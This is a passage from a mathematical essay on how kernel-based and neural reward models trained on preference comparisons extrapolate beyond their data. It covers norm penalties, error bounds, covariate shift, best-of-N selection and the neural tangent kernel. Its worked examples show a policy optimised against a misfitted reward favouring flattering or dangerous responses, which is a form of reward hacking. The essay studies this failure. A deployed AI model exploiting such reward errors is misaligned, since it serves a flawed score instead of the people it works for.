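For the squared-exponential (Gaussian) kernel with length-scale 1, $k(x,x') = \exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$, we get $K = 2 - 2e^{-1/2} \approx 0.79$ and $\theta \approx 1.87$. (In the earlier notation this is $\gamma = \sqrt2$.) The fitted reward is now a bump centred on the winner minus an equal bump centred on the loser:

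$$\hat r(x) = 1.87\,\big[e^{-(x-1)^2/2} - e^{-x^2/2}\big].$$

A quadratic kernel, $k(x,x') = (1+xx')^2$, gives $K = 3$, $\theta \approx 0.81$ and $\hat r(x) = 0.81(x^2 + 2x)$.

| | Linear | Quadratic | Squared-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $x=-10$ | −16.3 | 64.8 | 0.00 |
| Score at $x=0$ (lost) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.74 |
| Score at $x=1$ (won) | 1.63 | 2.43 | 0.74 |
| Score at $x=1.54$ | 2.52 | 4.41 | 1.04 |
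| Score at $x=3$ | 4.90 | 12.1 | 0.23 |
| Score at $x=10$ | 16.3 | 97.2 | 0.00 |
| Predicted chance that 1 beats 0 | 84% | 92% | 81% |

The three models give similar predictions for the comparison they were trained on, but very different ones for flattery. The linear model gives a chance of about 1 in 2.4 million that a labeller would prefer the slightly warm response to the flattering one, while the squared-exponential model gives 68%. The quadratic model also gives a very high score to an extremely cold response, although the only labeller preferred more warmth to less.

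More labels for the same pair would not show how to score responses far from it, and they could make the extrapolation more extreme. If ten labellers all agreed about that pair, the linear model's score at 10 would rise from 16.3 to 33.6, even though nobody had judged a response near 10.

The squared-exponential model gives its highest score at about $x=1.54$, beyond the response that won. The bump centred on the winner is flat at its top, so a small step past the winner barely lowers that bump's contribution, while moving further from the loser reduces the amount subtracted. A policy that maximises this reward would therefore be warmer than anything the labeller saw, though only by about half a unit. With the kernel $\exp(-|x-x'|)$, whose bump has a sharp point, the highest score is exactly at the winner. So whether the model overshoots depends on how smooth the kernel is, which few people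 would think of as an assumption about human preferences.

### How different kernels extrapolate

The bound from the previous section, $|\hat r(x)| \le \lVert\hat r\rVert_k\sqrt{k(x,x)}$, generalises the example. For the squared-exponential kernel, the bound is the norm itself, about 1.66 in the example. For the linear kernel, $\sqrt{k(x,x)} = |x|$, so the bound grows without limit, and in the example the magnitude of the fitted reward equals the bound at every $x$. For the quadratic kernel, the bound grows like $x^2$. The norm penalty is finite in all three cases, but it guarantees bounded scores only when $k(x,x)$ is bounded.

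Even with a bounded kernel, the predicted reward may not return to zero away from the data. Periodic kernels, which people use for seasonal data, treat inputs one period apart as identical. With a period of 3, the response at $x=10$ would get the same score as the response at $x=1$, because they are three periods apart.

The reward does return to zero with a local kernel, one whose similarity falls to zero with distance. (With biased regularisation it returns to the chosen function $f_0$ instead.) *Gaussian Process with dissolution spline kernel* (2024) shows how this can cause problems when modelling how a substance dissolves over time. When the researchers left out the observations at two time points, the prediction sagged towards the prior mean of zero across the gap instead of rising steadily like the true curve. They attribute this to stationary kernels, which depend only on the difference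 between two inputs. But periodic kernels are also stationary, and their similarity doesn't fall to zero with distance, so the cause is that decay rather than stationarity.

The length-scale determines what counts as far from the data. If we raise it from 1 to 10 in the warmth example, the fitted reward peaks at about $x=10.5$ with a score of 0.30, six times the predicted gap between the two responses the labeller compared. When the compared responses are close together relative to the length-scale, the peak lies about one length-scale from their midpoint. A local kernel with a long length-scale therefore behaves much like a linear one over the range that matters.

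When we add kernels together, the one that grows fastest dominates the score far from the data. For example, if we add the linear kernel to the squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1, the score at $x=10$ is 11.4, almost all of it from the linear part.

For a reward model trained on comparisons, zero lies between the scores of the winners and the losers, so the return to zero does not make the model cautious. A policy would get a higher score for a response unlike anything in the data than for one resembling past losers. In the example, gushing flattery scores 0.00 and the neutral response scores −0.74, so the model predicts that flattery would beat neutrality 68% of the time.

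*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that the reward over prompts and responses lies in an RKHS, but it uses kernel ridge regression to estimate the probability that a response beats one drawn uniformly at random. Zero has a fixed meaning for this quantity. With a local kernel and no offset, an unfamiliar response would be predicted to have almost no chance of beating a random one, which is a very pessimistic score. The paper does not use this method for language models, partly because a random string of tokens is so easy to tell from real language that beating one shows very little.

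A reward model's inputs have many features, and some of them may never vary in the comparisons. *On the Correspondence between Gaussian Processes and Geometric Harmonics* (2021) observes that people seldom discuss how kernels extend functions in such directions. For the squared-exponential kernel, it reports that the function starts out flat as we move away from the surface on which the data lie. To see this in the example, add a second feature $z$, say the amount of technical jargon, which was 0 in both responses. The score becomes

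$$\hat r(x,z) = \hat r(x,0)\,e^{-z^2/2}.$$

A response keeps 96% of its score at $z=0.3$, 61% at $z=1$ and 1% at $z=3$. Small changes in jargon hardly affect the score, although no labeller has expressed a view on jargon. Larger changes move scores toward zero, which lowers the scores of good responses and raises those of bad ones.

So the same data and theorem can lead to opposite predictions, depending on the kernel. Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook* that the choice of kernel "determines almost all the generalization properties" of a Gaussian process model, which is also a fair description of the norm-penalised reward model.

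The choice affects performance in experiments. Pásztor and colleagues tested several algorithms on the Ackley function, a standard test function with many local peaks. Each algorithm repeatedly chose an input and received a yes-or-no label whose probability depended on the function's value there. Over 2,000 steps, an algorithm that assumed a linear reward fell further behind the optimum at a steady rate, because a linear function cannot approximate the Ackley function well. The kernel method did best, and it learned faster than an algorithm that treated every input as unrelated to the others.

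But this setting is more forgiving than a fixed set of comparisons, because an algorithm that chooses its own inputs gets labels where its extrapolation leads it, and those labels can reveal its errors. Several of the tests are also favourable because Kayal and colleagues build the test functions by fitting a kernel model to ten random values, which guarantees that the true function belongs to the RKHS. Their tests on the Ackley function and on restaurant reviews lack that guarantee.

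One response is to learn the kernel instead of choosing a standard one. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) argues that many standard kernels extrapolate poorly because they are stationary. Its method estimates the prior mean and covariance from past functions of the same kind, such as learning curves, which typically improve quickly and then level off. This could help with rewards if we had past reward functions measured in the regions of interest. If the past data also lack flattering responses, they provide no evidence about those responses for learning the kernel.

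### What a larger penalty changes

If the linear model's score at $x=10$ is too high, the obvious remedy is to raise $\lambda$. This does lower the score, but it does not change which response scores highest. Suppose the policy can produce any warmth from −10 to 10:

| $\lambda$ | Linear: score at $x=10$ | Linear: best $x$ | Squared-exponential: highest score | Squared-exponential: best $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
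| 0.01 | 33.6 | 10 | 2.25 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 16.3 | 10 | 1.04 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 10 | 0.23 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 10 | 0.03 | 1.54 |

With one comparison, as with the single label earlier, $\lambda$ changes the size of the fitted function but not its shape, so no finite value of $\lambda$ can change the ranking of any two responses. A flatter reward moves a KL-penalised policy less far from its reference policy, but in the same direction.

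For a linear reward with one feature, the same is true with any number of comparisons. The slope of the objective at zero weight is $-\frac12\sum_i (w_i - l_i)$ for every $\lambda$. Since the objective is convex, the fitted weight has the same sign as $\sum_i (w_i - l_i)$. The best response is therefore always at one end of the range, and $\lambda$ does not affect which end.

With more features or a nonlinear kernel, $\lambda$ can change the ranking by changing the relative weights of the comparisons. When $\lambda$ is very large, every margin is close to zero and every $\theta_i$ is close to $1/(2\lambda)$, so all comparisons get about equal weight. When $\lambda$ is small, comparisons the model fits badly get more weight. Changing $\lambda$ may therefore change which response scores highest, but the new one is not necessarily closer to the data, since the objective contains no term for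 distance from the data.

A new comparison can do what a larger penalty cannot. Suppose the labeller also prefers the response at $x=1$ to a warmer one at $x=3$, and refit all three models with $\lambda = 0.1$:

- In the quadratic model the best response moves to about $x=1.2$, and the score at $x=10$ falls from 97 to −77.
- The squared-exponential model's peak also moves back, to about 1.2, while its score at $x=10$ stays at practically zero.
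- The linear model's slope becomes −0.38. Its best response is now the coldest one available, $x=-10$, and it gets the original comparison wrong.

The linear model fails because it cannot represent a preference for moderate warmth, so the second label only reverses the direction of its error. The quadratic model can represent that preference, but a single label at $x=3$ moved its score at $x=10$ by 174 points.

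## How wrong can the reward be where there are no data?

The labels give no information about $v^*$, the true reward's unseen component. We can still bound the error it causes if we know the true reward's norm, because the kernel and the labelled inputs determine how large an unseen component of a given norm can be at each point.

### A bound for exact labels

Suppose people could report the true reward $r^*$ exactly at the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and we choose the function of smallest norm that matches every report. This is minimum-norm interpolation, the limit of kernel ridge regression as $\lambda$ goes to zero. If $K$ is invertible, the fitted value at a new input is a weighted sum of the labels:

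$$\hat r(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i(x)\, r^*(x_i), \qquad w(x) = K^{-1}k_X(x),$$

where $k_X(x)$ is the vector of similarities $k(x_i,x)$. If $r^*$ lies in the RKHS, the reproducing property turns every value of $r^*$ into an inner product, so

$$r^*(x) - \hat r(x) = \Big\langle r^*,\; k(\cdot,x) - \sum_i w_i(x)\,k(\cdot,x_i)\Big\rangle_k .$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$|r^*(x) - \hat r(x)| \le \lVert r^*\rVert_k\, P(x), \qquad P(x)^2 = k(x,x) - k_X(x)^\top K^{-1} k_X(x).$$

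The power function $P$ is the distance, in feature space, from the new input to the span of the data. It is zero at every labelled input and never exceeds $\sqrt{k(x,x)}$.

In the earlier example with response lengths, a squared-exponential kernel and one label at 100 words, the power function is 0.14 at 110 words, 0.63 at 150, 0.93 at 200 and practically 1 at 400. If the true reward is $k(\cdot,2)$, which has norm 1, the bound at 200 words is 0.93 and the actual error is 0.86. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give a sharper bound that replaces $\lVert r^*\rVert_k$ with $\sqrt{\lVert r^*\rVert_k^2 - \lVert \hat r\rVert_k^2}$, the norm of the unseen component. In this example, the sharper bound equals the actual error of 0.86.

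The power function depends heavily on the kernel. With a linear kernel and a single feature, one exact label at $x=1$ makes $P$ zero everywhere, even at $x=10$. The error bound is then zero, but only because we assumed that the reward is linear.

For comparisons, we replace $k$ with the dueling kernel and bound the error in the gap between two scores. In the warmth example, suppose we knew the score gap between the responses at 0 and 1 exactly. With the squared-exponential kernel, our estimate of the score gap between the responses at 10 and 1 could still be wrong by as much as 1.34 times the norm of the true reward.

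### Gaussian processes and noisy labels

The formula for $P(x)^2$ is also the posterior variance at $x$ of a Gaussian process with covariance $k$ after exact observations. Kanagawa and colleagues show that $P(x)$ is both the root-mean-square error at $x$ when the reward is a random draw from the process and the largest error at $x$ over all fixed rewards of norm at most 1.

The formula for the power function $P$ contains no labels. If the label at 100 words were 50 instead of 0.5, $P$ would stay the same, even though that label suggests a much larger reward norm. Kanagawa and colleagues warn that the usual 95% band of a Gaussian process therefore needn't contain the true value 95% of the time, unless the function is a draw from that process. They recommend using the observed values to choose the kernel.

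With noisy labels, the corresponding quantity is

$$P_\eta(x)^2 = k(x,x) - k_X(x)^\top (K+\eta I)^{-1}k_X(x),$$

where $\eta$ is $n\lambda$ in the earlier notation for kernel ridge regression. Let $C$ be a known upper bound on $\lVert r^*\rVert_k$. A standard result, which *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025) uses to choose doses in cancer trials, gives a band of the form

$$|r^*(x)-\hat r(x)| \le \beta_n P_\eta(x), \qquad \beta_n = C + c\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_n + \ln(1/\delta)}{\eta}} .$$

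The band holds at every $x$ simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. The constant $c$ depends on the noise, and $\gamma_n$, the maximum information gain, measures how much $n$ well-chosen labels could reveal about the function. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) assumes a hard limit on the noise and obtains a deterministic band with the same structure.

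Repeating labels narrows the band mainly where the labels are. With $\eta=1$, increasing the number of labels at 100 words from one to a thousand reduces $P_\eta$ there from 0.71 to 0.03. At 200 words, $P_\eta$ falls only from 0.97 to 0.93. This is the value of the power function for exact labels, and more repetition cannot reduce $P_\eta$ below it.

Kayal and colleagues prove an error band for the predicted probability that one response beats another. The band's noise term grows with $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the inverse slope from the earlier example. With rewards from −5 to 5, as in that example, $\kappa$ exceeds 22,000 and $\sqrt{\kappa}$ is about 148, compared with about 2 when all responses are almost equally good.

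### The norm that nobody knows

All these bounds assume that the true reward lies in the RKHS and that we know an upper limit on its norm. The second assumption is common, and *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) cites six earlier works that make it. Wenzel and colleagues regard it as a serious obstacle in practice. Reasonable prior knowledge generally gives no such limit, and engineers who substitute a rule of thumb lose the bound's safety guarantee.

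The data don't supply the limit either. The interpolant has the smallest norm of any function that fits the labels, so its norm can't be larger than the true reward's and may be much smaller. In the example with one label at 100 words, the fit has norm 0.37 and the true reward has norm 1. Using 0.37 in the bound gives a maximum error of 0.34 at 200 words, but the actual error is 0.86.

Wenzel and colleagues propose a way around this for functions that are somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. They label increasingly dense grids of points, record how the interpolant's norm rises, and extrapolate to an infinitely fine grid. The method needs exact labels throughout the region of interest. Control engineers can sometimes get these from a simulator, but people who train reward models cannot. If they had such labels, they would have little need for the bound.

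The true reward may also lie outside the space. Every function in the RKHS of a continuous kernel is continuous, so a reward that drops abruptly when a response crosses some threshold is not in the space, and no finite $C$ makes the bound valid for it.

### Omission and commission

A reward fitted without a norm penalty can have an unseen component of its own, $\hat v$, which adds a term to the earlier formula for the error:

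$$r^*(x)-\hat r(x) = \big(r^*_S(x) - \hat r_S(x)\big) + v^*(x) - \hat v(x).$$

The last two terms are different kinds of error. An error of omission occurs when the true reward varies along a direction the data don't cover and the fit gives that direction zero weight. An error of commission occurs when the fit gives such a direction a non-zero weight that no data support.

The representer theorem proves that a norm penalty sets $\hat v = 0$. The penalty therefore removes errors of commission, but it cannot remove errors of omission, because $v^*$ depends on people's preferences, not on the fit. Errors of commission return with the alternatives described earlier: a penalty on absolute weights, unpenalised functions, or a starting function $f_0$ with its own unseen component. Trained neural networks can also keep unsupported weights from their initialisation.

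As an example of omission, suppose each response has two features, its helpfulness $h$ and the amount $g$ of dangerous information it contains, and the true reward is $h - 5g$. The developers filter out dangerous responses before labelling, so $g=0$ in every comparison. With a linear kernel, many comparisons and a negligible penalty, the fitted reward is $h$.

| | True reward | Fitted reward (omission) | Fit with a stray weight of +2 on $g$ (commission as well) |
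|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response, $h=2$, $g=0$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous response, $h=3$, $g=1$ | −2 | 3 | 5 |

The norm-penalised model scores the dangerous response higher because it is slightly more helpful. The model with the stray weight also rewards the danger itself, so a policy optimised against it would produce dangerous responses even when they were no more helpful. The penalty prevents this, which is a real benefit, but a policy optimised against the penalised model would still choose a response of any degree of danger if it were even slightly more helpful.

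The power function at the dangerous response is 1, the length of the part of its features that the comparisons never covered. Multiplying this by the norm of the true reward, $\sqrt{26}\approx 5.1$, gives a bound of 5.1, and the actual error is 5. Someone who knew the true norm could have used the bound as a warning, but someone who used the norm of the fitted weights, which is 1, would have expected an error of at most 1.

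A reward model can also reward features that people do not value without making any errors of commission. Suppose quality $q$ and length $l$ always rise together in the data, so every labelled response has $q=l$, and the true reward is $q$. The norm penalty splits the weight evenly and gives $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 l$. A padded response with quality 2 and length 10 then scores 6, while a response with quality and length 5 scores only 5. Most people would call the weight on length spurious, but the fit has no unsupported component in the theorem's sense. The error is one of omission, because the true reward varies in the direction where quality rises and length falls, but the data do not vary in that direction and so the fit has no component there.

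### A test distribution that shifts

The bounds so far concern single inputs. Statisticians more often study the average error under covariate shift, where training and test inputs come from different distributions but are labelled in the same way. Let $p$ be the density of the labelled inputs and $q$ the density of the inputs on which the model will be used.

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study kernel ridge regression under two conditions on the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. In both cases the true function lies in the RKHS and the labels are noisy numbers. If the ratio never exceeds $B$, ordinary ridge regression with a well-chosen $\lambda$ is near-optimal, meaning that no method can have a much smaller worst-case error. For a kernel with $D$ independent features and noise of variance $\tau^2$, the average squared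 error under $q$ is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\tau^2 B D\log n}{n}.$$

Under this shift, $n$ labels therefore give a guarantee about as strong as $n/B$ labels from the policy's own distribution would. If the policy produces some kind of response 10,000 times as often as the labelled sample did, $B$ is at least 10,000, so 200,000 labels give a guarantee no stronger than about 20 such labels would.

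A larger shift calls for a smaller norm penalty, although someone worried about off-data behaviour would probably be tempted to increase it. The squared bias in the bound is proportional to $\lambda B$, so a penalty that adds little bias on the training distribution can add a lot elsewhere. For one common class of kernels, the best $\lambda$ is proportional to $B^{-1/3}$, so a shift with $B=1{,}000$ requires a tenth of the penalty that would be best with no shift.

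A hard limit on the norm works worse than a penalty, even if the limit equals the true norm exactly. Ma and colleagues construct problems in which $B$ grows as $n^{2/3}$ and the worst-case error falls to zero for ridge regression but not for the norm-limited fit. In their simulations, the norms of the good fits rose well above the true norm as $B$ increased.

The ratio can also be unbounded. If the training and test inputs are normal with variances 0.9 and 1, the ratio tends to infinity in the tails. For such cases, Ma and colleagues require only that the average of the squared ratio under $p$ is at most a finite $V^2$. Their method weights each training example by its ratio, capping weights at $\sqrt{nV^2}$ so that a few examples cannot dominate. For kernels with bounded eigenfunctions, this is again near-optimal, with $V^2$ in place of $B$ and some extra logarithmic factors. In the example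 above, $V^2$ is about 1.006, so this factor barely increases the error bound. If the training variance were 0.5 or less, $V^2$ would be infinite and the theorem would not apply.

The weighted method requires knowing the ratio, whereas the unweighted one needs only an upper limit on it but relies more on the assumption that the true function lies in the RKHS. In *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression*, Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues (2025) report a result by Gogolashvili and colleagues that when the true function lies outside the space, unweighted ridge regression need not converge to the best available approximation under the test distribution, however many labels it gets, a problem that weighting corrects.

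None of these theorems helps with the dangerous response. It has zero probability in the filtered data, so the ratio and $V^2$ are both infinite.

### Test inputs chosen by the score

Ma and colleagues fix $q$ before seeing the labels. Optimisation breaks this condition because the policy's distribution depends on the fitted reward, including its errors. Suppose 1,000 responses all have a true reward of 0, and their fitted scores have independent errors with standard deviation 0.1. A response picked in advance has an expected error of 0, but the highest-scoring response has an expected error of 0.32.

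Under best-of-N sampling, the reward model's mean squared error on the selected response is at most $N$ times that on an ordinary one. A response can win only if it is one of the $N$ draws, so selection makes it at most $N$ times as probable as before. The bound holds even though the selection depends on the fitted reward. At $N=100$, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 could therefore grow to 1.

Picking the highest-scoring response can greatly increase the reward model's error. If one response in 100 has a score that is too high by 1, the others have no error, and the overrated responses score highest, then best-of-100 picks an overrated response 63% of the time. The root-mean-square error is 0.1 on ordinary samples but 0.8 on the responses picked this way, so the reward model would look very accurate in a test on ordinary samples.

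Kayal and colleagues' confidence band applies to a pair of responses fixed in advance, and requires that the labelled inputs were chosen without regard to the labels. InstructGPT's data did not fully meet the second condition, because some of the compared responses came from policies trained on earlier labels. To cover every response an optimiser might choose, Kayal and colleagues add the logarithm of the number of candidates inside the square root in the band's noise term. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, this makes the noise term about 17 times as wide at the 95% level.

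Bands that hold at every $x$ simultaneously, such as the one with $\beta_n$, remain valid however we choose $x$. Let $\hat x$ be the response with the highest fitted score and $x^\circ$ the one with the highest true reward. Applying the band at both points, and using $\hat r(x^\circ) \le \hat r(\hat x)$, we get

$$r^*(x^\circ) - r^*(\hat x) \le \beta_n\big(P_\eta(x^\circ) + P_\eta(\hat x)\big).$$

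The choice of $\hat x$ does nothing to keep $P_\eta(\hat x)$ small, so a policy that maximises $\hat r$ may end up where the guarantee is weakest.

### How much best-of-N loses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) work out the harm from commission errors in a simple model of best-of-N. They represent each response as a vector of features drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The true reward is linear and depends only on features in a subspace $V$. The fitted reward is also linear and agrees with the true one on $V$, but it wrongly gives weight to features orthogonal to $V$.

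Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and let $\rho s$ be that of the spurious part of the score. Their calculation takes the two parts to be uncorrelated. The fitted score then has standard deviation $s\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. Let $M_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ independent standard normal variables, which is close to $\sqrt{2\log N}$ for very large $N$. The expected score of the selected response is

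$$s\sqrt{1+\rho^2}\; M_N .$$

On average only a fraction $1/(1+\rho^2)$ of any score is true reward, because that is the true reward's share of the variance. So the selected response has an expected true reward of $sM_N/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. If we could select by the true reward itself, we would get $sM_N$. Best-of-N therefore loses a fraction

$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

of the attainable reward. The loss is 29% for $\rho=1$, 55% for $\rho=2$ and 68% for $\rho=3$.

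The factor $M_N$ cancels, so more samples do not reduce the fraction. They supply responses with higher true reward and responses with larger spurious scores in the same proportion, and no information for telling them apart. With $s=1$ and $\rho=2$:

| $N$ | Score of the selected response | Its true reward | Attainable true reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 1.54 | 0.85 |
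| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 2.51 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 3.24 | 1.79 |

The shortfall grows in absolute terms, but the true reward keeps rising too. The model therefore does not produce over-optimisation, although Yu, Wu and Block observe it in their own experiments. It also leaves out omission by assumption, since the true reward has no component outside $V$. If $V$ is the span of the data, a norm penalty would set the stray weights to zero, and best-of-N would lose nothing. (Yu, Wu and Block's own remedy is to subtract an estimate of uncertainty from the score.)

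The fitted reward can also omit part of the true reward. Suppose the fit is correct on $V$ and zero elsewhere, while the true reward also has an unseen part, uncorrelated with the rest and with $\rho$ times the rest's standard deviation. The same calculation, with the fitted and true rewards swapped, gives the same fractional loss. A norm penalty doesn't reduce this loss, because the fit already has no weight outside $V$.

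Omitting a feature can do much more harm when it is correlated with one that the fitted reward includes. In a Gaussian model, the fraction of the attainable reward that best-of-N keeps is the correlation between the fitted score and the true reward, which can be negative. In the example of dangerous responses, the true reward is $h-5g$ and the fitted reward is $h$. Suppose that, among the policy's responses, $h$ and $g$ are jointly normal with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.5, because more helpful answers tend to contain more dangerous detail. The selected response then has an expected score of $M_N$ and an expected true reward of $-1.5M_N$. Going from 10 samples to 1,000 raises the expected score from 1.5 to 3.2 and lowers the expected true reward from −2.3 to −4.9.

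## Does the theorem apply to neural reward models?

The bounds so far assume a fixed kernel. A neural reward model starts from a language model, and whether it has such a kernel depends on which weights the developers train. If they train only the last layer, the representer theorem applies exactly. For extremely wide networks, a similar formula holds, with one important addition. For networks whose features change during training, as in the InstructGPT reward model, the theorem is at best an approximation.

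### A linear head on frozen features

In many reward models, the language model turns the prompt and response into a vector $\phi(x,y)$, the hidden state of its final layer, and a linear head computes the score as a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. All eight open reward models tested in *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) have this form.

If the developers freeze the language model and fit only $\theta$, with a penalty on its squared length, the features are fixed and the kernel is their inner product, $\phi(x,y)^\top\phi(x',y')$. The theorem then implies that the fitted $\theta$ is a linear combination of the feature differences $z_i$ of the labelled pairs.

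The theorem restricts the reward head's weights less as the data grow. A hidden state typically has a few thousand coordinates, while preference datasets often contain tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Once there are as many linearly independent differences as coordinates, they span the whole space, so every weight vector is a combination of them and the theorem rules none out. For example, a head could satisfy the theorem whether it strongly rewards or strongly penalises flattery.

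What matters now is how much the comparisons varied along each direction. Let $\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, restate a result of Zhu and colleagues for weights fitted by maximum likelihood. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert_A = \sqrt{v^\top A v}.$$

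Here $d$ is the number of features, $B$ limits the length of the weight vector, $\gamma$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at the largest score the assumptions allow, and $C$ is a constant. The parameter $\lambda$ can be any positive number. If the features of two new responses differ by $\phi$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the error in their predicted score gap by the right-hand side times

$$\sqrt{\phi^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi}.$$

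This factor is large when the comparisons barely varied along $\phi$. Multiplying it by $\sqrt\lambda$ gives $P_\eta$, the power function for noisy labels, of the dueling kernel, with $\eta = n\lambda$.

Suppose again that the true reward is $h-5g$, where $h$ is helpfulness and $g$ is dangerous information, but that the developers' filter misses one dangerous response. Of 10,000 comparisons, 9,999 are between responses that differ by 1 in helpfulness, and one is between responses that differ only in danger, also by 1. The differences now span the whole plane, but with $\lambda = 0.0001$ the factor is 1 for a unit difference in helpfulness and 71 for a unit difference in danger. If 100 of the comparisons had varied danger, the factor for danger would be about 10.

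The single comparison about danger also has little effect on the fit. If the labeller prefers the safe response and we use a penalty of $\frac{n\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, the fitted weight on danger is −0.40, while the true weight is −5. If the weight on helpfulness is correct, the dangerous response from the earlier table ($h=3$, $g=1$) scores 2.6 and the safe one ($h=2$, $g=0$) scores 2, so a policy would still choose the dangerous one, even though every direction now appears in the training data.

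Mukherjee and colleagues show a similar effect with film reviews. Most annotators preferred positive reviews, a minority preferred concise ones, and each group had its own reward model. The trained language model served the minority worse as the minority got smaller. The minority needed a share of about 20% to reach rough parity. They attribute the worse result to the minority's reward model, whose error is controlled only in the few directions that its comparisons cover.

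Bad weights on a few directions can cause many ranking errors. Liu and colleagues collected pairs of a good response and a flawed one of similar length and style, and picked the three or four kinds of flaw that each reward model handled worst. For each kind, they averaged the shift in hidden state from the good response to the flawed one over the pairs the model got wrong. They then subtracted the head's component along these directions, multiplied by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.5 depending on the model. Without retraining, this raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by 21 percentage points on average for those kinds of flaw. The representer theorem doesn't rule out such weights if the training comparisons span those directions, which they probably do in datasets of ordinary size.

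### Very wide networks and their starting point

When training changes every layer, a kernel can still come from the network's gradients. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the score of a network with weights $\theta$, and let $f_0$ be the network before training, with weights $\theta_0$. For small changes in the weights,

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla_\theta f_0(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The change in the score is linear in the change in the weights, with the gradient acting as the feature vector. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of these gradients, $\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x')$. As the layers become infinitely wide, each weight has to move so little that the kernel stays constant throughout training. With squared error and a small enough learning rate, gradient descent then converges to

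$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big),$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels. The bracket holds the untrained network's errors on the training inputs, and the kernel determines how far their correction carries over to other inputs. The formula is that of biased regularisation in the limit of a vanishing penalty, with the untrained network as the starting function. (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, print $f_0$ at the new input inside the bracket, where its values at the training inputs belong. The slip does not affect their theorems, which average over initialisations for which $f_0$ has mean zero.)

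Reward models minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, which may have no finite minimiser, so training may have nothing to converge to. A kernel formula nevertheless holds at every stage of training. With winners $w_i$ and losers $l_i$, each gradient step moves the weights by a combination of the differences $\nabla f_0(w_i)-\nabla f_0(l_i)$, so

$$f(\cdot) = f_0(\cdot) + \sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\big[\Theta(\cdot,w_i)-\Theta(\cdot,l_i)\big].$$

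The coefficient $c_i$ is the learning rate times a sum over the training steps. Each term is the probability that the model gave, at that step, to the option the labeller did not choose. Stopping early keeps the coefficients small, much as a norm penalty does.

The important difference from the representer theorem is the term $f_0$. A norm penalty removes the unseen component because that component increases the penalty without improving the fit to the training data. Without a penalty, nothing drives gradient descent to remove it. Yu and colleagues prove that it remains in a two-layer network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) when only the first layer is trained. On each training example, the gradient for a unit's weights is a multiple of the input. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace $V$, every update does too, so the part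 of the initial weights orthogonal to $V$ never changes.

So errors of commission can survive training. If a linear head starts with a weight of +2 on danger, and the options in each comparison never differ in danger, the weight will still be +2 after training. This is the stray weight in the earlier table, and the training loss would not reveal it.

An explicit penalty would eventually remove the stray weight, but perhaps not within a normal training run. Under gradient descent with the penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, a weight that the data do not affect shrinks at each step, by a fraction equal to the learning rate times $\lambda$. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used a learning rate of 0.00001 to train the reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. At that rate, with $\lambda = 0.01$, 10,000 steps would remove only about 0.1% of the weight.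 The representer theorem describes the minimiser of the penalised objective, and a short run can end far from that minimiser.

The optimiser also matters. Adam, which is popular for language models, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its updates can leave the span of the data. Suppose a linear head starts at zero and the only comparison has a feature difference of (2, 1). Plain gradient descent keeps the weights proportional to (2, 1), but Adam's first step is the same size in both coordinates. A response with features (1, −2), which is orthogonal to the data, therefore scores 0 under gradient descent but gets a negative score under Adam. Yu and colleagues say their result covers preconditioned methods, which rescale gradients in this way, but in general it does not cover Adam.

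### What a pretrained model brings with it

A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model rather than random weights, so any effect of that starting point that survives training could be systematic. Christian and colleagues looked for such effects in ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while the Gemma-based models did the same for words about relationships, such as "love".

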